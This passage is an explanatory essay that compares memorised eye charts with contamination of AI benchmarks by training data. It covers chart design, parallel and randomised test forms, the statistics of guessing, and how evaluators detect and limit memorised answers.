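# What randomised eye charts suggest about memorised answers in AI benchmarks

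## How a test can be passed from memory

As a young man, the future US president Harry S. Truman wanted to be a soldier, but West Point rejected him because of his eyesight. Without glasses, his vision was 20/50 in his right eye and 20/400 in his left, which on its own was past the usual threshold for legal blindness. He still got into the Missouri National Guard in 1905. According to *Captain Truman*, a lesson sheet for schools from the Truman Library, he did so by secretly memorising the eye chart.

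The date is less certain than the story. The Truman Library Institute's *Captain Truman* (2018) also gives 1905, but the Truman Library's *Museum Guide in English* (2026) says he memorised the chart when he returned to the Guard in the First World War. The Truman Library's *Missouri National Guard, Office of the Adjutant General, State of Missouri Records* show that he had a physical examination on both occasions, so either date is possible.

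The Guard wanted men who could see, but its examiner could record only that Truman had named the right letters. Usually someone who names the right letters can see them, so nobody needs to separate the two. Recruits to the British army once had to count black dots from 16 feet. *Progress of the Medical Sciences*, an old medical digest, says that passing corresponded to being able to see a three-foot bull's-eye at 600 yards. A recruit who had heard the number of dots from a friend would also have passed, but knowing the number would not have helped him see the bull's-eye.

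Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is taken to measure. Memorising answers is only one way a test can lose validity. The same digest criticised the British standard for admitting short-sighted men who had passed honestly but could not see a man more than 400 yards away, compared with 1,200 yards for a normal eye.

AI benchmarks can lose validity the way Truman's eye test did. A benchmark is a set of items with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI models. An item is a single question or, in an eye test, a single letter. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, and that text may include the benchmark's questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. A model trained on the questions may work out the answers by reasoning or recall them from its training, and the score looks the same either way.

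### How an eye chart works

Visual acuity is the finest detail an eye can resolve. An examiner measures it by showing smaller and smaller optotypes (letters or symbols designed for eye tests) until the examinee can no longer name them. The result depends on the angle each letter takes up at the eye, which is set by the letter's height and its distance. Every letter looks twice as big from half as far away, so the examiner has to fix where the examinee stands.

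The Dutch ophthalmologist Herman Snellen, whose chart dates from 1862, drew his letters on a five-by-five grid, so each stroke is a fifth of the letter's height. His reference letter spans five minutes of arc (a minute is a sixtieth of a degree), so its strokes span one minute. At 20 feet, or 6 metres, this letter is a little under 9 millimetres tall, and someone who can just read it has 20/20 vision. By March 1898, according to *Training the Sight*, the public services and some railways were asking job candidates to read capitals of this angular size.

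*A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes* gives Snellen's formula for acuity as V = d/D. Here d is the test distance, and D is the distance at which the smallest letter the examinee can read would span five minutes of arc, which is roughly the farthest a normal eye could read it. For a person with 20/40 vision, d is 20 feet and D is 40, so they have to come to 20 feet to read what a normal eye reads at 40.

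Researchers usually prefer the logMAR scale. A logMAR score is the base-10 logarithm of the minimum angle of resolution, which is the smallest detail the eye can resolve, in minutes of arc. An eye with 20/20 vision resolves one minute and scores 0. An eye with 20/40 vision resolves two minutes and scores 0.3, and one with 20/200 vision scores 1.0, so higher scores are worse. Each line on a logMAR chart has five letters, which are about 26% larger than those on the line below, so a line is worth 0.1 and a letter is worth 0.02. Someone who reads all of the 0.1 line and three of the five letters on the 0.0 line scores 0.04.

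On this scale, Truman scored about 0.4 in his right eye and 1.3 in his left. If he had recited a modern chart down to the 20/20 line with only his left eye open, the examiner would have recorded a score thirteen lines better than that eye's true acuity.

### How benchmark questions get into training data

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used benchmark with thousands of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from philosophy to electrical engineering. An evaluator gives the model each question with its options, and a program compares the model's choice with the answer key. The score is the share of correct choices.

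Training is where the trouble starts. A language model takes in text as a sequence of small pieces, or tokens, and assigns a probability to each one given all those before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which means raising the probability of whatever token really came next. If a web page prints a benchmark question followed by its answer, the same adjustment makes that answer more probable after that question. Nobody has to label the page as a test, and the model has no separate place where it stores exam answers.

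Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways benchmark material can get into a model's training. A program that collects web pages for training can pick up the benchmark's own files from wherever its makers posted them. It can also pick up blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions that discuss the questions. Developers later fine-tune their models on collections of questions and answers, some of which contain benchmark-like items. And a developer who wants a higher place on a leaderboard can train on the test itself.

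Public benchmarks are hard to keep out of training data because people quickly copy them into repositories, discussion forums and other datasets, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. Developers can filter their training text for exact matches, but this misses paraphrases and translations. It may also miss fragments of solutions, records of discussions and synthetic text, according to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026). Synthetic text is a problem because many developers train new models partly on the output of older ones, and an older model can pass on an item it has memorised. Some items are also older than the benchmark. If its makers took them from existing exams, a model may have trained on those exams.

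*Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool for finding exact strings of words in web-sized collections of text. Its search of DCLM-baseline, a training corpus with text up to 2022, flagged 27.7% of the entries in MMLU as contaminated and 32.6% of those in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The ARC-Challenge rate was 17 times the rate in the Pile, a corpus that ends in 2020. But a newer corpus, a single unfiltered web crawl from January 2025, had lower rates than DCLM-baseline for most benchmarks, probably because it is smaller and covers one moment instead of a decade.

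These percentages show how much was available to learn, but not whether a given model learned it. They also don't measure the exposure effect, the change in a score caused by having seen the items before, which researchers have measured by experiment. Outsiders can rarely tell what a particular model learned. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical essay, cites a review of 55 studies that sorted contamination into types, from exact copies to leakage of the task as a whole, and found no detection method that was reliable for all of them. The essay concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out, which seems right, but how far that should lower trust in a score depends on the size of the exposure effect.

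### Three things a test-taker can learn

A person or a model preparing for a test may memorise the answers to its particular items. Truman did this with an eye chart, and it would not have helped him on a chart with other letters. Earlier researchers, whose work Reddy M and Karmakar summarise, looked for such memorisation in models by hiding one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, telling the model which option was right, and asking it to supply the missing text. Knowing anatomy helps a model find the right answer but is little help in reproducing the exact wording of a wrong one. Leading commercial models filled in hidden MMLU options far more often than would be expected by chance. Some hidden options can be guessed, such as the next number after 10, 20, 30, but long verbatim matches are hard to explain unless the model had encountered the question before.

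An examinee can also learn the test's format and good tactics for it. Many modern eye charts use only ten letters. Someone who knows this has a one in ten chance of being right with a blind guess, against one in 26 for someone who thinks any letter could appear, and seeing a round blur narrows the choice further. If the examiner scores letter by letter and doesn't deduct for mistakes, it also helps to keep guessing after the letters have blurred. Two people with identical eyesight can therefore get different scores because one of them stopped guessing sooner.

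Models can similarly learn to put an answer in the form that the scoring program accepts, or to rule out the options that question-writers typically use as padding. A whole field can also adapt to a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on the validity of benchmarks, describes how developers keep the techniques that raise the score on a popular benchmark and drop the others, until the remaining methods are specially suited to that benchmark. This can inflate results even if no model has seen any of the questions.

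Finally, the test-taker may acquire the ability itself, such as sharper sight or a real grasp of contract law. The score should reflect only this ability. Some familiarity with the format does no harm and may even help, because a model that knows the answer but writes it in a form the scoring program cannot read gets an unfairly low mark. The score becomes less valid when the test-taker has any advantage that would disappear if the examiner tested the same ability in another way.

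### Where eyes and models differ

Truman deliberately learned one chart, whereas a model may absorb millions of test items without anyone intending it. *Measuring what Matters* considers contamination likely even where developers act in good faith. A contaminated score therefore doesn't prove cheating, and an honest developer may not know that the score is contaminated. Examiners also have more control over a chart, because a benchmark can't be hidden again once it is published. In *Does the EyeChart App for iPhones Give Comparable Measurements*, the researchers kept their charts out of sight between tests and screened participants with a different chart from the one in the experiment.

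The other difference is that an eye chart measures a sensory limit, which practice at reading charts is not supposed to change. If an examinee with unchanged eyes and the same glasses suddenly reads four more lines, the examiner has good reason to doubt that the chart measured their eyesight correctly. The limit is not entirely fixed, however. *Training-induced recovery of low-level vision followed by mid-level perceptual improvements* describes a patient with a developmental difficulty in recognising objects and faces, whose acuity improved during months of visual training and stayed better for more than four years.

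A benchmark measures knowledge or reasoning, which training is meant to improve. Suppose a model's score on law questions rises after its developer adds a large collection of legal text to the training data. The model may have learned law, or the collection may have contained the questions. Both are probably true if it included exam-practice sites. Similarly, a medical student who works through a thousand practice questions may learn medicine, memorise answers, or both.

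This makes the boundary of contamination unclear, a problem eye charts don't have. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* suggests that evaluators ask whether a model has already encountered enough related information to point toward the correct answer. Taken literally, that would include any good textbook, even though developers want models to learn from textbooks. It is more useful to define contamination narrowly, as the presence of the benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. This includes reworded copies of questions but not chapters that teach the subject.

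### The remedies

Eye clinics have long dealt with memorised charts in two ways. One is to print parallel forms, which are versions of the test with different items, designed to measure the same thing at the same difficulty. Matching the difficulty takes care because even single letters vary. *A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes* reports that 94% of tested eyes read Z correctly and only 70% read S. The best-known set, ETDRS, has three charts. In *Visual Cortex Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy Patients*, a trial of a treatment for diabetic eye disease, the examiner used one chart for the right eye and another for the left so that patients could not use letters they remembered from testing the other eye. The second way is to have a computer choose the letters at random for each sitting.

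AI evaluators have tried three more ways to stop models from passing a test from memory. They rewrite existing questions, changing the names, numbers or wording, often with an item generator (a template, program or model that produces new items). They collect questions that date from after a model's training text ends. They also use held-out questions, which are hidden from both the public and the developers of the tested models. Al-Lawati and colleagues discuss all three and propose another, which is to publish only the intermediate numbers that a model computes from each question. A developer could then run the test but would have no text to train on.

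## Printed eye charts made in several versions

In 1843, nineteen years before Snellen published his eye chart, Heinrich Küchler, a doctor in the German town of Darmstadt, published a set of three. He made three "to avoid memorization", according to Colenbrander (2001) in *The Historical Evolution of Visual Acuity Measurement*. An examiner who suspected that a patient knew one chart could use another.

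Küchler started around 1835 by cutting pictures out of almanacs and pasting them on cardboard in order of size. According to *A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes*, he soon noticed that people recognised dolls more easily than guns, so the result depended on the picture as well as its size. His 1843 charts used words instead, one per line, according to *What is Visual Acuity?* by the chart manufacturer Precision Vision. LITFL's short biography *Heinrich Küchler* describes twelve lines of decreasing size. A year later Küchler wrote that test objects should differ only in size and that the steps between sizes should be as equal as possible, two rules that chart designers still follow.

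The evidence for his motive is thin. It comes from Colenbrander, and the manufacturer's page repeats it almost word for word. *A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes* lists instructions from Küchler's manual, such as using daylight from the side, noting unusual weather, and testing the poorer eye first, but none of them mention memory. Testing the poorer eye first still limits cheating, whether or not Küchler intended it, because the patient reads only the large print with that eye, and the better eye can see that print anyway. A patient who starts with the better eye reads the small print aloud and may repeat it from memory when the other eye is tested.

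Few doctors took up Küchler's charts, and Snellen's spread instead. The British military medical service ordered a thousand copies of Snellen's chart in 1864, which helped make it popular around the world. Its popularity also meant that more people could study the letters before a test.

### Making the versions equally hard

If a patient does worse on a second chart, they may have memorised the first one, or the second may be harder. AI researchers face the same uncertainty when they write a second version of a maths test and a model does worse on it.

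Snellen's design made it difficult to match two charts. His letters grew by a factor of 1.25 to 1.5 from one line to the next, so a one-line difference represented a larger change in acuity in some parts of the chart than in others. The number of letters also varied from line to line. In 1868, John Green, an eye doctor in St. Louis, proposed a chart whose letters grew by the same factor at every line, but his colleagues largely ignored it.

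More than a century after Snellen, the Melbourne researchers Bailey and Lovie solved most of these problems. In *New design principles for visual acuity letter charts* (1976), they argued that the reader should face essentially the same task at every size. This requires equally legible letters, the same number of letters in each row, and uniform spacing, because a letter is harder to read when others crowd around it. If the letters also shrink by a constant ratio, only size changes from row to row, as Küchler had wanted.

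*Visual acuity testing. From the laboratory to the clinic* (2013) explains that Bailey and Lovie's design came from research on people with very poor sight, which needed more precise measurements. Stopping cheats was not their main aim, but the design also made parallel forms practical. If every line has the same structure, a designer can change the letters and leave everything else alone.

In 1982 the US National Eye Institute used this layout for the charts of the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS), a large trial in patients with eye damage from diabetes. *New visual acuity charts for clinical research* (Ferris, Kassoff and colleagues, 1982) describes three printed charts. Each line has five of the ten letters that the vision researcher Louise Sloan had designed in 1959: C, D, H, K, N, O, R, S, V and Z. Each chart has 14 lines and 70 letters, and the lines run in equal steps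 from logMAR 1.0 to −0.3. Some letters are harder to read than others, so the designers chose combinations that made the lines equally difficult overall.

In *How to Achieve Near-Normal Visual Acuity with Bevacizumab in Diabetic Macular Edema*, a study of a drug for swelling in the retina, the examiners used chart R to find the right lenses and charts 1 and 2 to test vision. Finding the right lenses means asking the patient to read the same letters repeatedly, so it makes sense to use different letters for the test. Since each eye has its own chart, the examiner no longer has to begin with the poorer eye.

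### Do the versions agree?

The designers of the ETDRS charts compared charts 1 and 2. They recruited people with eyesight between 20/15 and 20/30, fitted them with the right lenses and tested one eye of each person on both charts. Half read chart 1 first and half read chart 2 first. Everyone came back between one and 24 hours later and read the charts in the opposite order. The reprinted text of the paper gives 112 participants but describes two groups of 66, which would make 132. The 66 may be a misprint for 56.

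Scores on the two charts did not differ significantly. People scored better at the second session by an average of less than half a letter (less than 0.01 logMAR), which just reached statistical significance (P = 0.05). Since a gain that small was detected, a much bigger difference between the charts would probably have been detected as well.

The gain at the second session is also a rough measure of the exposure effect, because everyone had already read both charts once. Even half a letter may overstate what they remembered, because acuity scores can also rise with practice, as *Very Similar Spacing-Effect Patterns in Very Different Learning/Practice Domains* notes. Participants in that study of learning had to find the gap in a ring, so they had no letters to memorise.

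So reading a chart once in the ordinary way seems to do little for the next score. But these readers had no reason to cheat, because nothing depended on their results, and nobody had asked them to remember the letters. Their eyesight was also good enough to read most of the chart, so memory could help only on the last few lines. The study shows that honest patients can take the test twice, but not what would happen with someone like Truman, who studied the chart because he needed to pass.

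In *Relative letter and position difficulty on visual acuity charts*, Ferris, Freidlin and colleagues (1993) used the records of 3,710 patients from the diabetes trial to examine how well the designers had balanced the lines. Near the limit of their vision, patients had more trouble with the four curved letters (C, D, O and S) than with the six made of straight lines. They were also more likely to misread letters at the end of a line than at the beginning. Two charts could therefore use the same letters equally often and still differ in difficulty if one had more of its curved letters at the ends of lines. Researchers later proposed a revised set of ETDRS charts to reduce the differences between lines.

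### A new set of letters

Changing the letters themselves takes more work. Greek and Cyrillic lack several of the Sloan letters, so Plainis, Tzatzala and colleagues at the University of Crete designed charts that most Europeans could read. In *A Modified ETDRS Visual Acuity Chart for European-Wide Use* (2007), they kept H, K and O and replaced the other seven letters with A, B, E, P, T, X and Y. They drew the new letters to Sloan's specifications and kept the ETDRS layout, but they still had to check whether the new charts gave the same scores.

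The team tested 227 pupils, aged 14 on average, at two secondary schools in Heraklion. Each pupil read one standard and one new chart with each eye, and the team randomised the order of the four charts to limit any effect of learning. On average, the pupils scored 0.02 better (about one letter) on the new chart with the right eye and 0.03 better (about one and a half letters) with the left. For about 95% of the eyes, the difference between the two scores was within roughly 0.1 of the average difference.

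The paper reports that the average differences were not statistically significant, but this seems inconsistent with its own figures. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.05. With 227 pupils, the standard error of the average is 0.05/√227, or about 0.003, so an average of 0.02 is more than six standard errors from zero. The new charts were almost certainly a little easier. A difference of about one letter hardly matters for most purposes, and a clinic comparing old and new scores could add 0.02 or 0.03 to the new ones. This kind of adjustment for unequal difficulty is called equating.

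Plainis and colleagues also measured the difficulty of each letter separately. Five experienced observers looked at single letters on a screen, in seven sizes, and named each one or guessed. For every letter, the team fitted a curve to the share of correct answers:

P = 1 − (1 − g) exp(−10^(b(x − t)))

Here x is the size of the letter in logMAR and b is the steepness of the curve. The chance of a lucky guess, g, is 1/18, because the observers knew there were 18 possible letters. The threshold t is the size at which an observer names the letter correctly about 65% of the time, so a hard letter has a high threshold.

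A was the easiest letter to read and B the hardest. Their thresholds were 0.23 log units apart, so an observer needed B to be about 1.7 times as large as A to read it equally well, a difference of more than two lines on a chart. Swapping letters at random to make a second version could easily produce a line much harder than its neighbours.

Averaged over ten letters, however, the old and new sets were about equally hard. If anything, the new set was slightly harder in the paper's summary figures, although the pupils found the new charts slightly easier. Plainis and colleagues point out that single-letter thresholds can't accurately predict a chart's difficulty, partly because neighbouring letters interfere with each other. A designer can use the thresholds to choose promising letters, but has to test the finished chart on people. According to Precision Vision, researchers have since validated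 the European charts in Greece, Bulgaria and Belgium.

Some logMAR charts have had less careful treatment. *A history of visual acuity testing and optotypes* reports that more than ten new designs have appeared since Bailey and Lovie's. On some of them, letters that should span five minutes of arc span anywhere from 4 to 6.4. The largest are 1.6 times the size of the smallest, a difference of two lines. A clinic that switched between such charts to stop patients memorising the letters could introduce an error as large as the one memorisation would cause.

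### What a memorised line is worth

Because every letter on an ETDRS chart counts for 0.02, it is easy to calculate how much a cheat would gain. Suppose someone's eye has a true acuity of 20/40, or logMAR 0.3, and they have learned some of the lines just below the last one they can read. If they recite n letters that they can't see, the examiner records

score = 0.3 − 0.02n.

| Lines learned | Letters recited | Recorded logMAR | Recorded acuity |
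|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 20/40 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 20/32 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.1 | 20/25 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.0 | 20/20 |

Memorising three lines, or 15 letters, is enough to turn a score of 20/40 into 20/20. Someone who guessed blindly at those letters, knowing that the chart uses ten different ones, would get only one or two right on average.

Whether anyone would notice depends on the chart's retest variability, which is how much a score varies between sittings when the eye has not changed. On ETDRS charts, the standard deviation of repeated scores is about 0.04, or two letters. Both scores contain error, so the standard deviation of the difference between them is 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. About 95% of differences should then fall within 1.96 times this figure, or ±0.11. Plainis and colleagues cite similar published ranges, from ±0.07 to ±0.11, for people with normal sight.

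One memorised line improves a score by 0.1 logMAR, which would usually pass for ordinary variation. *How sensitive to clinical change are ETDRS logMAR visual acuity measurements?* (2003) tested how small a change the chart can detect. The researchers moved people with normal eyes nearer to the chart or farther from it to change their scores by a predictable amount. The chart could reliably detect a change of 0.2, with false positives and missed changes both below 5%, but not a change of 0.1 or less.

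The same paper explains why clinics miss more changes than they might expect. Suppose a clinic ignores any difference smaller than 0.11 to keep false alarms rare. If a patient's acuity really changes by exactly 0.11, random error will push the measured change below the cut-off about half the time. A one-line gain from memorisation is slightly smaller than 0.11, so the clinic would miss it slightly more than half the time.

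Blurred vision makes memorised lines even harder to detect. Plainis and colleagues report that published retest ranges go up to ±0.24 with small amounts of blur, which could hide two memorised lines. People with blurred vision also have the most reason to memorise a chart. An old-fashioned Snellen chart has a range of about ±0.33 when the examiner gives credit only for whole lines, as is usual, so even three memorised lines might not stand out. In *Reliability of the Snellen chart*, McGraw, Winn and Whitaker (1995) told doctors that better charts were available, and the difficulty of detecting memorisation is one more reason to agree with them.

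On an ETDRS chart, a gain of three lines would stand out only if the examiner had an honest earlier score to compare it with. Truman's examiner in the Guard may not have had one. Even with an earlier score, the examiner would know only that the result had changed. *A randomised, double-masked phase III/IV study of the efficacy and safety* of the drug Avastin, in patients with abnormal blood vessels under the retina, counts a gain of 15 letters after a year as an improvement, but someone could also gain 15 letters by memorising three lines.

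Memorising the chart is less of a problem in a drug trial than in a test of one person's eyesight. Researchers assign patients to treatments at random, so memory should raise both groups' scores by about the same amount and leave the difference between them intact. When the authorities test a recruit or a driver, they want to know whether that particular person can see, and there is no comparison group to cancel out the effect of memory.

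### Catching someone who knows the chart

In their 1976 paper on chart design, Bailey and Lovie recommended changing the test distance when an examiner has to validate a score or suspects that someone is faking. This check doesn't need a second chart, and equal logarithmic steps make the score easy to correct for the new distance.

The person with 20/40 vision who has memorised three lines recites the chart down to the 20/20 line at 4 metres and scores 0.0. The examiner then moves the chart to 2 metres, where every letter looks twice as large. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, an honest reader can now read three more lines, and their score stays the same after the examiner adds 0.3 to correct for the shorter distance. The cheat can now see the three memorised lines but can neither read nor recite the ones below. They stop at the same line as before, so their corrected score is 0.3, which is their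 true acuity.

Retesting at a shorter distance works only against someone who has memorised part of the chart. A person who knows all 70 letters can recite three more lines, as many as an honest reader would gain. They need to know roughly where to stop, but that is not hard to work out.

Switching to another version reveals when someone has memorised an entire chart, as long as they haven't also memorised the other. The ETDRS set is weak in this respect because it contains only three charts, which have been public for decades and are sold by manufacturers. To score 20/20 on any of them, someone with 20/40 vision would have to memorise three lines from each, or 45 letters in all. If the clinic uses only charts 1 and 2 to test eyes, as is usual, they would need just 30 letters, about as much to memorise as three phone numbers.

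Choosing among the three charts at random would not help much. The top lines have different letters on each chart and are large enough for someone with 20/40 vision to read. The cheat could recognise the chart from its first line and then recite the right small letters.

Printing more charts would make memorising them harder, but only gradually. Each new chart adds another 15 letters to learn, while its designers have to balance the lines and test it on people, as the team in Crete did with 227 pupils. Once the chart is on sale, anyone can learn it. If a computer draws new letters for each test, there are no fixed lines to memorise.

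## Digital eye charts that draw new letters each time

In the 1980s Michael Bach, a vision researcher at the University of Freiburg, began writing a program to measure visual acuity on a computer screen. *Freiburg vision test (FrACT)* (Bach, 2024) describes a recent version, which shows one optotype at a time, a ring with a gap known as a Landolt C. The computer randomly picks which of eight directions the gap faces, and the examinee presses a button to indicate the direction. Remembering the directions from yesterday's test would not help, because today's will be different.

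### How the computer finds the threshold

The first ring has a size of logMAR 1.0, or 20/200, which most people can see easily. The program halves the size after each right answer until the examinee makes a mistake. Each halving lowers the logMAR value by 0.3, so someone with good eyesight sees rings at 1.0, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 within the first few seconds. On a printed chart, they would have to read ten lines to reach 0.1.

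After the first mistake, the program switches to a method called Best PEST. This assumes that the chance of a right answer follows an S-shaped curve, which rises from the guessing rate for tiny rings to nearly 100% for large ones. The steepness of the curve is fixed in advance, so the program only has to work out its position. That position is the threshold, t. After every answer, the program calculates how probable all the answers so far would be for each possible threshold:

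L(t) = ∏ P(xᵢ, t) × ∏ [1 − P(xⱼ, t)]

Here P(x, t) is the chance that someone with threshold t gets a ring of size x right. The first product covers the right answers and the second covers the wrong ones. The program takes the value of t that makes L largest as its current estimate and shows the next ring at that size.

Suppose someone gets the first four rings right and misses the fifth, at −0.2. Their threshold is unlikely to be 0.7, because they would have needed lucky guesses at 0.4 and 0.1. It is also unlikely to be −0.5, because then they would have seen the ring they missed. The most likely value is about halfway between the last ring they got right and the one they missed, so the sixth ring appears at about −0.05. The estimate then moves towards smaller sizes if they get that ring right and back up if they get it wrong. Later answers change the estimate less, and the final estimate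 is the score.

This is efficient because most of the rings are close to the limit of the person's vision, where an answer is most informative. It can also be discouraging, since the person spends most of the test looking at rings they can barely see. In an 18-ring test, Bach's program makes the 12th and 18th rings three times as large. These add little information about acuity but help keep people motivated.

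Other computerised tests use simpler rules. *The Electronic Visual Acuity Tester* (Vision in Preschoolers Study Group, 2004) describes one for young children that uses only the letters H, O, T and V. The letters shrink from 20/100 until the child makes a mistake. The program then goes back up two sizes and shows up to four letters at each size. If the child gets three right, the letters get smaller. If the child gets two wrong, the program shows three easier letters to regain the child's attention, then tries the failed size again. The score is the smallest size at which the child named three letters correctly.

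With a printed chart, the child would see the same letters on the second attempt and might repeat an answer from the first. The computer draws new letters, so remembering the first attempt doesn't help. The group tested 1,195 children this way, and about 97% completed the test for both eyes. They always tested the right eye first, but the left eye's scores were no better on average, so there was no sign that practice with one eye helped the other.

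### Do screens and printed charts agree?

The electronic ETDRS test is a computerised version of the printed ETDRS charts. In *A computerized method of visual acuity testing*, Beck, Moke and colleagues compared the two in 265 patients at three clinics. They tested one eye of each patient twice on screen and twice with the printed charts.

The two tests ranked patients in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.96 for the first scores and 0.97 for the repeats. Scores also varied about equally on retesting. On the screen, 89% of second scores were within 0.1 logMAR of the first, compared with 87% on the printed charts, and 98% were within 0.2 on both. Beck and colleagues concluded that a change of 0.2, or ten letters, is unlikely to be measurement error on either test.

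But a high correlation doesn't mean the scores are equal. If one test made everyone's eyesight look exactly one line worse, the correlation would still be perfect. Campo Dall'Orto, Facchin and colleagues (2020), in *Measurement of visual acuity with a digital eye chart*, found a difference of this kind. They tested 52 adults, aged 20 to 31, with a paper chart and with randomly drawn Sloan letters on a screen. One of the screen tests used QUEST, an adaptive method that, like Best PEST, chooses the next letter size from the answers so far.

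The average score was −0.13 with QUEST and −0.21 on paper, so people scored almost four letters better on paper. The researchers suspect that this was because the screen was 5 metres away and the paper chart only 3. The participants wore their everyday glasses or none, and anyone slightly short-sighted would have had more trouble at the longer distance. If the researchers are right, drawing the letters at random had little to do with the difference. A clinic that changed from one set-up to the other would still need to adjust the scores to make them comparable, or it might mistake the change of equipment for a loss of sight.

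QUEST was more repeatable than the paper chart. Based on retests a week later, about 95% of changes in participants' scores should fall within ±0.07 for QUEST and ±0.11 for the paper chart.

### Why there is nothing to memorise

Suppose a program fills each line with five different letters from the ten Sloan letters. It can choose any of the ten for the first position, any of the remaining nine for the second, and so on. The number of possible lines is

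10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 30,240.

If letters can repeat within a line, the number rises to 10⁵, or 100,000. Without repeats, the three lines between 20/40 and 20/20 could appear on a screen in 30,240³ combinations, or about 28 trillion. Someone who memorised a few thousand of them would almost certainly see one they had not memorised.

Campo Dall'Orto and colleagues write that random presentation eliminates the problem of memorisation. That is probably right, but the evidence is this arithmetic, not an experiment with people who tried to cheat. Their participants had no reason to cheat, and their scores barely improved when they saw the same paper chart again after a week. Scores improved by 0.004 on the paper chart and by 0.012 on the randomly drawn lines, both less than one letter.

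The examinee can still learn which ten letters the program uses, and some examiners tell them. In *Acuity Comparison Methods via Timed Test-Retest Precision of Matching-Card e-ETDRS* (2023), each participant had a laminated card showing all ten Sloan letters in alphabetical order. The card does no harm because the test measures how small a letter someone can read, and everyone in the study could presumably recognise a K if it was large enough. On a test of facts, however, someone who had learned the answer to every item in the pool would get full marks whichever items the computer drew.

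Knowing the pool does make guessing slightly easier. Many charts count a line as read if the examinee gets at least three of its five symbols right, which is the rule in *Assessment of Visual Acuity and Stereopsis in Older Adults*, for example. If p is the chance of guessing one symbol correctly, the chance of passing a line by guessing is the sum of the chances of getting exactly three, four and five right:

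P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three symbols are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose four. With ten letters, p is 0.1, so

P = 0.0081 + 0.00045 + 0.00001 = 0.00856,

or about 0.9%. Someone who thought that any of the 26 letters could appear would pass about 0.05% of lines. Learning the pool therefore makes a lucky pass about 16 times as likely, but it remains rare.

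Many charts for children, and for adults who don't read the Latin alphabet, use an E that points up, down, left or right. With only four possible answers, p is 0.25, and

P = 0.0879 + 0.0146 + 0.0010 = 0.1035,

or about 10%. A smaller pool makes a random draw much easier to beat:

| Pool | Chance of guessing one symbol | Chance of at least three of five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 letters | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
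| 8 directions of a ring | 1 in 8 | 1.6% |
| 6 letters | 1 in 6 | 3.5% |
| 4 directions of an E | 1 in 4 | 10.4% |

The chance of gaining three lines by guessing, which means passing three lines in a row, is about one in 1.6 million on a chart that uses ten letters and about one in 900 with the tumbling E. If the examiner scores letter by letter, someone guessing blindly at 15 Sloan letters gets 1.5 right on average, which improves the score by 0.03 logMAR. Memorising the same 15 letters on a printed chart improves it by 0.3.

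These calculations assume that each letter is drawn independently. If the five letters in a line are all different and the examinee knows it, they can avoid repeating a guess, which raises their chance of passing from 0.9% to 1.1%. The children's test with H, O, T and V has a similar weakness, because the program never shows the same letter twice in a row. A child who has just read an H and cannot make out the next letter has a one in three chance of guessing it, instead of one in four. Few four-year-olds are likely to exploit this, but any rule that makes a draw less random gives the examinee some information.

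The sums also assume that people guess at random, but often they can rule out some letters. *Does stochastic resonance improve performance for individuals with higher autism-spectrum quotient?* reports an online experiment in which people identified letters with different amounts of noise added. Random guesses should have been right one time in nine, but for most letters the rate was closer to one in two, because some letters are hard to confuse with each other. Someone who could narrow each letter down to two possibilities would pass half of their lines.

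This kind of guessing is harder to call cheating, because a person has to see something of a letter to rule out the others. But it helps people who know which ten letters the chart uses more than people who don't. Giving everyone a card with those letters removes that difference.

### The cost of drawing letters at random

The designers of the printed ETDRS charts balanced the lines for difficulty, but a computer that draws letters without restrictions will sometimes produce a hard line and sometimes an easy one. The four curved Sloan letters (C, D, O and S) are harder to read than the six straight ones. A program that picks five different letters can produce 252 sets, ignoring order. Six of these contain all four curved letters and another six contain none, so each extreme occurs in about 2.4% of lines.

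If the program allows repeats, the imbalance is worse. The chance that a line has at least four curved letters is

5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.087,

or nearly 9%, and the chance that it has none is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Two people with the same eyesight could get different scores because one of them had to tell an O from a C and a D while the other had a row of straight letters.

The order of the letters also matters, because a letter is harder to read with neighbours on both sides. *Binocular summation in high and low contrast letter acuities* found that in the bottom two rows of Bailey and Lovie's high-contrast chart, people recognised the first letter more often than the middle ones, by up to about 40%. A random draw can put the hardest letters in the middle of one line and at the ends of the next.

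#### Balanced draws

The simplest remedy is to restrict the draw. A program could require every line to have two curved letters and three straight ones, which is what five different letters would contain on average. There are 6 ways to choose the curved letters, 20 ways to choose the straight ones and 120 ways to arrange all five. That leaves

6 × 20 × 120 = 14,400

possible lines, almost half of the original 30,240. If the program also fixes which positions the curved letters occupy, 1,440 lines remain. Three such lines can still appear in about 3 billion combinations, far too many to memorise. So a designer can give up most of the randomness to make the lines fairer and lose almost no protection against memorisation.

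The protection against guessing gets slightly weaker. Someone who knows that the second letter must be curved has a one in four chance of guessing it, instead of one in ten. A designer who wants to balance the lines should therefore vary the positions, or at least keep them secret.

#### More trials

A person who is shown more letters is less likely to get an unusually hard or easy set. A longer test also reduces the effect of lucky guesses and lapses in attention. Bach measured the benefit with 78 pairs of runs by 26 people, who each did some runs through a cloudy plastic sheet that blurred the rings. After six rings, the 95% limits for the difference between two runs were ±0.46 logMAR, or more than four lines. They fell to ±0.17 after 18 rings and ±0.12 after 48.

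Random error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. Bach found that this rule fitted quite well if he left out the first three rings, which nearly everyone gets right:

limits ∝ 1/√(n − 3)

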